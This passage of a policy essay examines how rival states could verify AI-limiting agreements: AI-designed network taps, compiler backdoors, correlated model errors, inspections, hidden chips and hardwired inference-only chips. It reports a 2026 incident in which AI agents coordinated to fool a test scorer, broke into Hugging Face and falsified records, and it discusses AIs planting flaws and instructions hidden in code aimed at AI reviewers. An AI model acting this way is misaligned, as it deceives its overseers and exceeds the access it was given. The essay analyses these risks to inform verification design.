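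Rivals will also apply better AI to satellite images and job advertisements whether or not they have an agreement, so the fair test is how much the reports add to what they could infer anyway. This is a weaker defence, because a modest official report may confirm a guess that would otherwise stay uncertain, and the state with the better analysts would gain more from it.

Short, fixed answers therefore seem to meet much of the objection as long as everyone complies. They help less after the first NO, because the inspecting party will want to know which chips were involved, for how long and for what purpose, and each answer reveals more to a rival that has become better at drawing conclusions.

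## Trusting a design whose author may be wrong or deceptive

Suppose an AI system designs a network tap, two rival states install it, and it leaks data. The AI may have made an honest mistake, such as using a counter too small for the numbers it must hold. The design may have met every line of the specification and still failed its purpose, because the specification didn't say that the tap must not send radio signals. Or the AI itself, the company that trained it or the state that runs it may have planted the leak.

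| Problem | Checks likely to reveal it | Why it may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | A proof, tests with extreme values, a second program that does the same job | Other designers and reviewers make the same mistake |
| Design that misses the purpose | People who compare the specification with what they wanted, and teams paid to cheat the device | The proof and the tests rely on the same faulty specification |
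| Planted flaw | A design so simple that engineers can account for every part, and reviewers with no tie to the author | The author chooses a trigger that the tests don't cover |

A planted flaw can look exactly like a mistake. Engineers can repair it without knowing whether it was deliberate, but after a mistake they would look for similar ones, while after sabotage they would have to distrust everything else from the same author, including the tests and explanations.

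Whether a flaw gets reported also depends on who planted it. A state will keep quiet about a flaw it planted. But a flaw that an AI planted for its own ends probably helps neither state, so engineers on both sides have good reason to report it.

### Corrupt tools

Careful reading doesn't help if the tools that process a program are corrupt. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler, which turns a program's readable *source code* into machine instructions, is itself a program, and programmers usually make a new version by translating its source code with the old one. The attack works roughly as follows:

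1. The attacker changes the compiler so that it adds a secret entrance whenever it translates the program that checks passwords.
2. He also makes it add both changes whenever it translates a compiler.
3. He translates the altered compiler once and then restores the clean source code.
4. Anyone who translates the clean source code with the corrupt compiler gets another corrupt compiler.

Thompson tried this on a real victim and could then log in without a password. According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, the victim noticed nothing even when examining the machine instructions, because the compiler had also rigged the tool that displays them. If one state supplied such a compiler for the tap, the tap could still leak even if both states read the source code and proved it correct.

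Wheeler (2005), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, offered a partial answer that needs a second, unrelated compiler:

1. The examiners translate the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler. The result has different machine instructions from the suspect compiler but should do the same job.
2. They use this result to translate the same source code again.
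3. They compare the outcome with the suspect compiler, bit by bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden addition, the two files are identical, because two programs that do the same job produce the same translation. A hidden addition makes the files differ. The comparison works only if the compiler translates the same text the same way every time and the second compiler does not contain the same hidden addition, though it may have other faults.

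Rival states are well placed to use this method because each can supply a compiler that the other's agencies had no chance to alter. The protection would be much weaker if the same AI had written both compilers. A compiler written before capable AI existed would avoid that problem.

A match shows only that the machine instructions correspond to the source code, so someone still has to examine the source code for flaws. In a mailing-list exchange with Wheeler, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, Evron (2009) objected that the same doubt applies to every link in the chain of trust, until people take something on faith. Wheeler replied that examiners can treat other components as part of the "compiler". That works for software, but nobody can compare two chips bit by bit, so detecting factory tampering requires physical checks.

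### Programs that fail together

The states could ask several AIs to write the same program, run all the versions and accept the majority's answer, instead of trusting one AI. Engineers call this *N-version programming*. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form with two programs to control its wing flaps, and the system disconnected itself if they disagreed for long.

The method works best if the programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether they do, with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests and then ran on a million more.

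Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9 per cent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 tests, about ten times as many as expected if their failures had been independent. In two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student checked for only one of these angles. Knight and Leveson think the students misunderstood some geometry and computer arithmetic. They don't blame the specification, which they had rewritten after an earlier experiment ran into ambiguities. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

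*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Twenty-three models from several developers each wrote the program in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the 200 tests.

| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the experiment | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed in a million tests | 6 | 27 |
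| Tests in which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | About 126 | About 115 |

If the 17 Rust programs failed independently, we would expect about five coincidences among them, but there were 419. The AI programs as a whole may look closer to independence because most of their 115 expected coincidences involve one very poor program that failed 10,469 tests.

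Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many AI agents wrote programs that calculated the circle passing through all three points, which is sometimes much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points don't fit. The mistake appeared in programs from different developers and in different languages.

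Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 tests and a group of three failed 131. But the worst groups still failed 419, because voting corrects an error only when the majority doesn't share it. Ron and colleagues consider the method useful in practice, and for accidental faults they are probably right. Knight and Leveson were more cautious about systems that lives depend on, and a tap that protects a state's secrets is more like those systems.

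### How often AI models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

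Some of this agreement may come from errors in the answer key, because two models that both answer correctly are counted as making the same mistake when the key is wrong. Such errors would also make the best models look especially alike. But the research on programs doesn't rely on such an answer key, and its findings are similar. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 per cent, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the gain was about a quarter of what independent failures would have given.

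The programs shared failures even more often on extreme inputs, such as the largest permitted number, which an attacker will try first. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made hardly any difference, and changing the model helped more than changing the programming language.

Voting among models can be less accurate than relying on one model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent.

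The last figure is the encouraging one for design review, because reviewers don't need to vote. If one of 15 AI systems finds a real flaw, engineers can confirm it even if the other 14 missed it. The states should therefore examine every reported flaw, which will take longer because many of the reports will be false.

Collecting reports cannot help with flaws that no reviewer notices. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested three AI models on real software security flaws, and all three consistently missed four kinds. One kind exposed data that only insiders should see, and the models couldn't tell from the code which data were confidential. A reviewer of a network tap would have the same difficulty unless somebody told it exactly what counts as a secret.

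### What shared blind spots do to a review

Suppose two AI reviewers each miss 10 per cent of the flaws in a design. If their misses are independent, both miss 1 per cent of the flaws. If the second reviewer misses 60 per cent of what the first one missed, both miss 6 per cent. The 60 per cent is an assumption and differs in kind from Kim and colleagues' figure, which is about choosing the same wrong answer. If every further reviewer also misses 60 per cent of what is left, the states need six reviewers in total to get below 1 per cent.

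The reviewers' reports can conceal the problem. One way to estimate how many flaws a design contains is to compare two reviewers' lists, much as biologists count fish by tagging one catch and seeing how many tagged fish turn up in the next. The estimate is the number on the first list times the number on the second, divided by the number on both. Here is the result for a design with 100 flaws:

| | Independent reviewers | Second misses 60% of what the first missed |
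|---|---|---|
| Flaws on each list | 90 | 90 |
| Flaws on both lists | 81 | 86 |
| Different flaws found | 99 | 94 |
| Estimated total | 100 | About 94 |
| Flaws that remain | 1 | 6 |

In the last column, the reviewers have found 94 flaws, and the estimated total is also about 94. The review looks thorough because their lists overlap so much, but six flaws remain.

More testing doesn't solve this. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that tests cannot establish the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs, whether engineers use one version or several. To be 95 per cent confident that a tap has less than a one-in-a-million chance of leaking on any day, the states would need about three million days of leak-free operation. That would take about eight years with a thousand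 taps. Even then, the test would cover only accidental leaks, because an attacker can wait until it is over.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues the opposite, that AI reviewers can replace human ones. It proposes that several independent AI reviewers must all approve a program. It also concedes that a model may overlook the kinds of flaw that models of its own family tend to write, and recommends specialised security models as a remedy. Those models may well find more flaws, but showing that their remaining blind spots differ would require measuring how often they miss the same flaws.

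*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. An AI reviewer may therefore overrate a design by a similar AI, even without any intent to deceive.

### AI systems that aim at the test

In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, which is well documented, AI systems tried to pass a test in a way its designers did not intend. Early reports said the systems broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found a different main motive. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records.

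About 1,200 AI agents were supposed to work alone on hacking exercises, but faults in the test made the tasks impossible for many of them. They found a way to exchange messages and organised joint projects to fool the automatic scorer. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They also expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, and put much of their effort into defeating this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

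About 7 per cent of the records METR studied contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsifications were small and obvious trials. METR found no large falsification but could not rule it out. Where the agents wrote down their reasons for tampering, they aimed to trick the scorer and did not mention tricking people.

The incident shows that many copies of a model can cooperate against a test, and that some will risk failing their own task to help the others. It doesn't show how often an AI would cheat when asked to design a tap, because the exercise was about hacking, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for it, and most of the agents ran on a research model that the company never meant to release.

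States that commission a design should accept "this cannot be done" as an answer, ideally with a proof. Perhaps no tap can detect every secret training run and also reveal nothing else, and an AI that has to deliver one anyway may produce a design that merely passes the tests. The states should also ignore the AI's own records of its tests and repeat the tests on computers that it has never been able to reach.

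METR also had a problem that treaty inspectors might share. The records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model. As an analyst, GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was supposed to examine, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

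### Safeguards and the trust that remains

| Safeguard | Whom or what states no longer have to trust | What they still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A design small enough to read | The author's explanations | The readers' attention, the tools and the manufactured device |
| A specification that people write first | The AI's choice of what to test | The people's foresight |
| Review by both states with their own AI systems | Any single state or developer | That the reviewers' blind spots differ and that each side reports what it finds |
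| Prizes for flaws | The skill of the official reviewers | That finders prefer the prize to a better offer |
| Replaceable parts | The first version | The replacements, and that no earlier flaw did lasting harm |

Keeping a design small is the most effective protection against planted flaws, because an extra part or an unexplained line is easier to find. Suppose an engineer can examine 100 lines of code an hour. She could read all 2,000 lines of a tap's code in 20 hours, so each state could easily have ten engineers review it separately. A program with a million lines would take her about five working years. She would have to rely on an AI's summary, so the states would again have to trust an AI.

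If people write the specification before the AI starts, the AI can't set itself an easy test. Each state could also write secret tests and publish only their digests, so that the AI can't fit the design to the tests and neither state can change them after seeing the design. The larger risk is that the people overlook something. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which researchers wrote two separate specifications in a formal language and compared them mathematically before any programming began. Two rival states could do the same, and each disagreement between their specifications would point to something that at least one side had missed or understood differently. Both sides might still overlook the same thing, such as radio signals.

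Review by rival states is probably the best protection against a flaw that one state or its AI company planted. It is less reliable against mistakes, because American and Chinese models may have learned from much of the same text and so miss the same errors. Before relying on this review, the states could plant known flaws in trial designs and measure how often both sides' systems miss the same ones. They could also have some engineers finish their review before seeing any AI's report, so that they are less likely to overlook a flaw because a model did.

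A design's author could also try to manipulate the reviewing AI. *The End of Code Review* warns that comments and names in a program can contain instructions to the AI reading it, and that nobody has fully solved this problem. Removing comments and replacing names before the review would help and would take little effort.

Once someone finds a flaw, the states should look for it in every related design. *SPECA* (2026) describes an audit of separately written programs that run the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. Checking whether a flaw known in one program also appeared in the others produced 76.5 per cent of the valid findings. The researchers hypothesise that teams who use the same AI tools now make the same errors.

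Prizes for finding flaws bring in people neither government would have hired. They require the states to publish the design, which is easier for a tap than for a commercial AI chip. But a flaw that lets a government copy a model worth billions of dollars may be worth far more to its finder than any plausible prize, so an unclaimed prize is only weak evidence that a design is sound. Prizes should work better for mistakes that many people could find, because anyone who keeps such a flaw secret risks losing the prize to someone else.

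With replaceable parts, the states can remove a faulty component without renegotiating the whole system, and they can combine parts from different designers. To prevent leaks, they could put two differently designed filters in series, so that a secret gets out only if both let it through. To catch violations, they could run two detectors side by side and investigate if either raises an alarm, though this would produce more false alarms. Neither arrangement relies on a majority vote, but both are much less useful if the two designers made the same mistake.

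Every replacement also gives an attacker a new opportunity, so it needs the same checks as the original part.

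## Whether better tools would change what states can agree

A network tap that both states have examined and accepted is useful only if they want an agreement that needs it. The United States and the Soviet Union spent years negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, and *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026, War on the Rocks) retells how the talks ended. By early 1963 Nikita Khrushchev had offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington was asking for seven. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit suspicious sites, and every visit would also have been a chance to spy. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that would have needed intrusive inspection.

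Daley points out that each number was a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. That seems right, but the episode also gives some support to the case for better instruments. A seismometer that reliably separated tests from earthquakes would have left the governments with less doubt to argue about, although they also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty.

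### Build the tools first

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse report that when an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would consider pausing frontier AI if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, partly because China might not pause too. A tool that showed what China was doing would remove that reason for doubt.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to start building such tools now. Its August 2026 report responds to the "Pacing the Frontier" letter with 23 recommendations. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would lead a verification consortium with industry. The consortium would build prototypes, open hardware test sites to companies and nonprofits, run prize competitions and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. Intelligence agencies would separately develop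 ways to monitor AI computing without the other side's consent.

The proposal doesn't depend on a slowdown being a good idea. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues write that they are not certain a slowdown's benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, and they chose measures that would do little harm if the danger never appeared. But they also recommend tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, to extend the American lead over China and gain time and leverage. Chinese officials might wonder why the United States is offering to build shared verification tools while trying to hold China back.

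The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario in July 2026 that describes what states could do with the tools. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. They locate the existing chips and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres, where each side's auditors can see what the other is doing. The two governments then raise a common limit on AI capability, and superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

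Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, estimates in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. He has recommended grants to organisations working on it. His estimate is at the optimistic end, since Harack and colleagues expected about five years of serious effort, though they used deliberately pessimistic assumptions.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* sets out three technical targets, any one of which would make its author confident that checks on inference could substantially slow secret training: a proof of work or memory that accounts for more than 95 per cent of computation, memory wipes every few minutes, or reruns that cut the capacity of covert channels below 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype that met any of these targets. Amodo Design estimates that wiping one tray of chips takes 43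 minutes, which is far too long for the second.

### Send inspectors now

*An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, a guest commentary published in AI Frontiers on 5 August 2026, argues that states do not have to wait for better tools. It proposes *whole-lab inspection*, in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies. They would have physical access to laboratories and data centres, and read-only access to company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use.

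Most AI companies already record much of what inspectors would need for their own purposes, including employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors could start with the jobs that use the most computing and ask whether they serve forbidden research. They could also limit how long AI agents work unsupervised, or measure how much a model improves after further training and stop its release if it improves too much. AI systems could help inspectors search the records. Unlike a network tap, a human inspector can interpret a vague rule and question an engineer.

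This would probably work for known laboratories, and much sooner than anything that needs new hardware, but each state's inspectors would learn the other's trade secrets. The counterargument is that these secrets leak anyway, because staff change jobs and publish research, and governments can bribe insiders or break into networks.

That point is fair for research ideas, but it is a weaker argument for opening everything. An inspector with access to the whole archive would get a complete and current copy, not just the parts a spy could reach. The country that is ahead would also give away more than it received. The precedent cited is the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's bases, but they could do so without learning how to build the weapons.

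States could combine the two approaches. Inspectors could count chips and question staff from the first month, and instruments, once tested, could do the checks that would otherwise require reading code. The writers expect a slowdown to leave time to develop better verification.

### Change what the chips can do

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a *hardwired pause*. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarises the plan. States would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make *inference-only* chips, which can run approved models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The older chips would gradually go out of service. People could keep using existing AI, and the pause could last a decade or more.

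The plan relies on the chip industry having few suppliers. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes all the most advanced machines for printing chips, and one German firm, Zeiss, makes their mirrors. Shipping one machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so it would be difficult to buy one secretly.

Some inference-only chips would have an approved model's weights built into their circuits. Such chips already exist. Techzine's *Why etching LLMs into silicon won’t remove the biggest bottleneck* reports that AMD has bought the inference chip specialist Taalas, and that Google has an internal chip that hardwires parts of its Gemini model.

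A chip with a model's weights permanently built in would make verification easier. Because training changes a model's weights, the owner couldn't train the built-in model, and inspectors would mainly need to know that the factory made the right chip. A more flexible design would keep the weights in memory and leave out operations that training needs, but inspectors would then have to argue that nobody could find any other practical way to train on it.

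Stopping training does not stop all progress. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a smaller model can match a frontier one on some tasks if its owner uses more computing power for each answer, for example by generating many attempts or letting the model reason for longer. Inference-only chips would make this cheaper. States could limit the number of chips as well as their type, but they would then lose some of the economic benefit that makes the pause attractive.

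The states would also have to monitor millions of older chips until they were retired. Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, concedes in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that the tools for this are still being developed. The hardwired pause would therefore need much of the same unfinished technology in its first years, though less of it later.

### How much a cheater stands to gain

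Verification technology may matter less than what each government wants. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged in July that binding US-Chinese agreements "with real teeth" were probably not possible yet, and recommended that each country take its own safety measures in parallel. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September, President Trump dismissed the risks and said the United States had to stay ahead of China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). Better verification might satisfy Vance, who asked whether China would pause, but it would not persuade Trump, because he sees no danger.

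Daley adds that the leading state has little reason to accept monitoring if it thinks a large enough lead would be permanent. Some simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Let *G* be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody finds out, *L* what it loses if the other side catches it, and *d* the chance of detection. If a caught cheater gains nothing, cheating pays on average when

(1 − d) × G > d × L

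so the chance of detection has to be at least G / (G + L) to deter it.

| Gain from undetected cheating, compared with the loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 1,000 times as large | 99.9% |

In the first row, inspectors and satellites may already be good enough. In the second, better tools could make an agreement possible. In the last, it is hard to see how any tool could be reliable enough. Disagreements about verification technology may therefore be disagreements about how much a state could gain by reaching superintelligence first. The calculation treats cheating as a single bet, but Eichengreen and his colleagues note in Mint that the states would face the same choice repeatedly, so a cheater could also lose all the future benefits of cooperation. This raises *L*, unless the winner expects never to need cooperation again.

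Better tools could also reduce the gain from cheating. If each government knew that the other would detect a secret project within weeks, neither could expect to get far ahead before the other reacted.

Chinese officials have particular reasons to distrust Western tools. American lawmakers want chip tracking to keep advanced chips out of China, so Beijing is unlikely to see the same technology as neutral. Calls for restraint also arouse suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called for a slowdown. Some Americans are suspicious too, including a financial analyst who told the Los Angeles Times that Anthropic and OpenAI want to shape regulation to prevent competition.

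### Can states find the hidden chips?

All these plans fail if one side can hide enough chips. Plan A estimates that China, if it began a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. It gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies in this range, assuming the United States carries out its own part competently.

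The table below applies these small percentages to today's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips, treating each as an H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak rate. The last row shows the roughly one million chips that Koopmanschap and Barten expect to remain unaccounted for even after further tracing from public records.

| Share hidden | Chips | Time to reach 10²⁵ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations |
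|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | About 2 weeks | About 4 years |
| 1.4% | 280,000 | About 1 day | About 3½ months |
| 5% | 1,000,000 | About 7 hours | About 1 month |

A ceiling of 10²⁵ operations therefore could not stop a state that had hidden chips on this scale. Fithian thinks cheaters would need far more computing than that to matter. He estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, and that an evader would have to exceed this to advance the frontier. That many chips would be much harder to hide than a few racks, but 280,000 might be enough, depending on how modern they are, so states could not safely dismiss the upper end of Plan A's range.

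Plan A gives a different reason for confidence. In one branch of its scenario, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the rest of the world has around 200 million and uses about half of them for AI research. That gives the open projects about 200 times as much computing power for research as the secret project. According to Alexander, the Plan A group calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, and gain a decisive advantage.

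This depends on keeping better training methods away from the secret project. Plan A therefore lets AI advance mainly through more computing, which inspectors can track, and restrains progress in algorithms. One critic in the AI Futures Project's online discussion thinks researchers will probably discover a method that produces superhuman AI on modest hardware, and wants the law to stop them from sharing such discoveries. Another participant points out that if only the two governments knew of such a method, each could run it without the other's knowledge. Supporters answer that most progress in algorithms depends on large experiments. Controlling the spread of new methods may still be the weakest point in Plan A, because inspectors can't detect them by counting chips.

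More computing is also risky, because governments could quickly turn the additional data centres to a new race if the agreement collapsed. A stricter version of the plan would limit chips but allow algorithms to improve.

New chips are easier to control than existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, and that the states could halt production if they had to. But every year without a register adds to the stock of older chips that somebody will later have to find.

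*AI breakout time* suggests a way to live with some hidden compute. States would set the limit low enough that a cheater would need a long time to get from the limit to a dangerous AI, giving the others time to notice and react. If the dangerous step takes 10²⁷ operations, a state with 100,000 hidden H100s would need about nine and a half months. If better algorithms halved the requirement every year, then after three years the step would take only about five weeks. Inspections that were frequent enough at the start would then come too late, and the states would have to lower the limit, inspect more often or find more of the hidden chips.

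### Whether the designer arrives in time

The engineering and research skills an AI needs to design a network tap and prove the tap's software correct could also help it build better AI. The Institute for Progress cites statements by leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic that AI could do all AI research by 2028. If work on the tools began in January 2027 and took one to two years, they would be ready between early 2028 and early 2029. By then, an AI capable of inventing them might be the kind of system the states wanted to limit.

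The forecasts may be wrong. The institute also cites a simple METR model in which over 99 per cent of AI research tasks are automated in 2032, and notes that Epoch AI's tests had shown no recent acceleration in AI capabilities as of August 2026. Four more years would leave much more time to test and install equipment.

The problem is more serious if the AI designer has to be very capable. Existing models, working with human engineers, can probably help with exact reruns or proofs about a small meter. For these jobs, states could set the capability ceiling above the designer's level and begin at once. But if designing the tools required an AI above the ceiling, states would have to build the kind of AI they feared in order to control it. They would do better to accept cruder tools and human inspectors in the meantime.

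An agreement would also need an exception for the design work itself. The AI Frontiers proposal would let companies keep training models for certain narrow purposes, including formally verified code. Such an exception could hide forbidden research, because software that makes a model repeat its work exactly runs on the same chips and takes many of the same skills to write as software that speeds up training. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes programs that would search everything an AI model reads and writes for signs of forbidden research. These programs would have to cover virtually every relevant cluster, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

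### Accepting a tool from the other side's AI

Neither state is likely to accept a sealed verification device designed by the other's AI, whatever proofs come with it. They are more likely to accept a design that each can build from its own parts, particularly if both helped write the specification.

A group that includes Chinese and Western researchers has begun to work out what such cooperation might involve. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, published on 24 November, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) examine how to turn broad goals into concrete claims that others can check. They discuss verification based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and ways to advance research on verification that both countries trust. They caution that the methods differ in maturity and need more testing, and that governments and industry must be involved.

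Joint research would help with AI-designed tools because neither side would have to search a finished product for hidden flaws. Engineers from both countries could follow the design from the start, and each side could keep its own record of every change. However, the paper was written by researchers and doesn't commit either government to anything.

Security agencies would limit the cooperation. The best way to test a tap is to attack it with the methods a real spy would use, but an agency that shows its rival a method can no longer use it elsewhere. Both teams would therefore hold back their best attacks, and one of those attacks might still defeat a tap that passed the joint tests. Each state could instead test privately and reject a design without giving a reason, which would protect its methods but allow it to delay the project indefinitely.

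Cooperation would also be unequal if one country had much better AI. But the weaker country could insist on designs its own engineers can check, because the stronger one would gain little from a tool its rival refused to install.

### Where the US-China dialogue stands

The US and Chinese governments are talking, but about something much less ambitious than a limit on AI. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested at the time that keeping the dispute over chip exports in separate meetings might improve the atmosphere. That could help diplomats, but they would eventually have to return to the dispute if an agreement involved counting chips.

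The United States and China agreed at a second summit in September on a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that the first formal talks were due in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported him saying that the work had begun and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

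Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that even for an incident channel, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship could support. He argued that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

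Daley thinks an exchange of warnings is more plausible than a cap, because both sides can keep developing AI. The exchange could also give verification tools a first, limited use. If companies kept tamper-evident records, a government could later show that a report was accurate without handing over all its files. A faulty tool would do less damage in such an exchange than in a treaty that limited training. The Institute for Progress would go further and use the dialogue to prepare verification measures.

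### After a violation comes to light

If monitoring revealed a secret training run with four months left, the other state could demand a halt, cut off supplies, resume its own training or attack the data centre. The proposal in AI Frontiers relies on such threats if either country refuses inspectors, including export controls, sabotage of chip suppliers, and cyberattacks that corrupt training data or damage chips.

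None of these is certain to work in four months. Export controls do nothing about chips the cheater already has, and sabotage requires knowing where those chips are. The writers also say retaliatory sabotage could lead to a wider conflict, one of the dangers they hope a slowdown would avoid. Halting chip production would hurt honest states too. A tool that detects cheating earlier makes the milder responses more useful, but someone must still be willing to use them on uncertain evidence.

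Even an agreement that everyone kept would not by itself end the period of acute danger from AI. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI propose would only give somebody time to make more powerful AI safe. The hardwired pause would last about ten years, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. It would also leave present models running, and the attack on Hugging Face showed that these can already break into other organisations' computers.

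Plan A assumes that its agreement will be temporary. Alexander cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the START treaties, which held for decades before Russia and the United States let the last one lapse in 2026. Hidden projects would also slowly advance, and dangerous training might one day need only the hardware of a university laboratory. The plan is therefore to cap AI at about the level of the most brilliant people, keep it in guarded data centres, and use it for roughly ten years to work out how to make more powerful systems safe. If that research failed, the states would have to extend the agreement while it became harder to verify.
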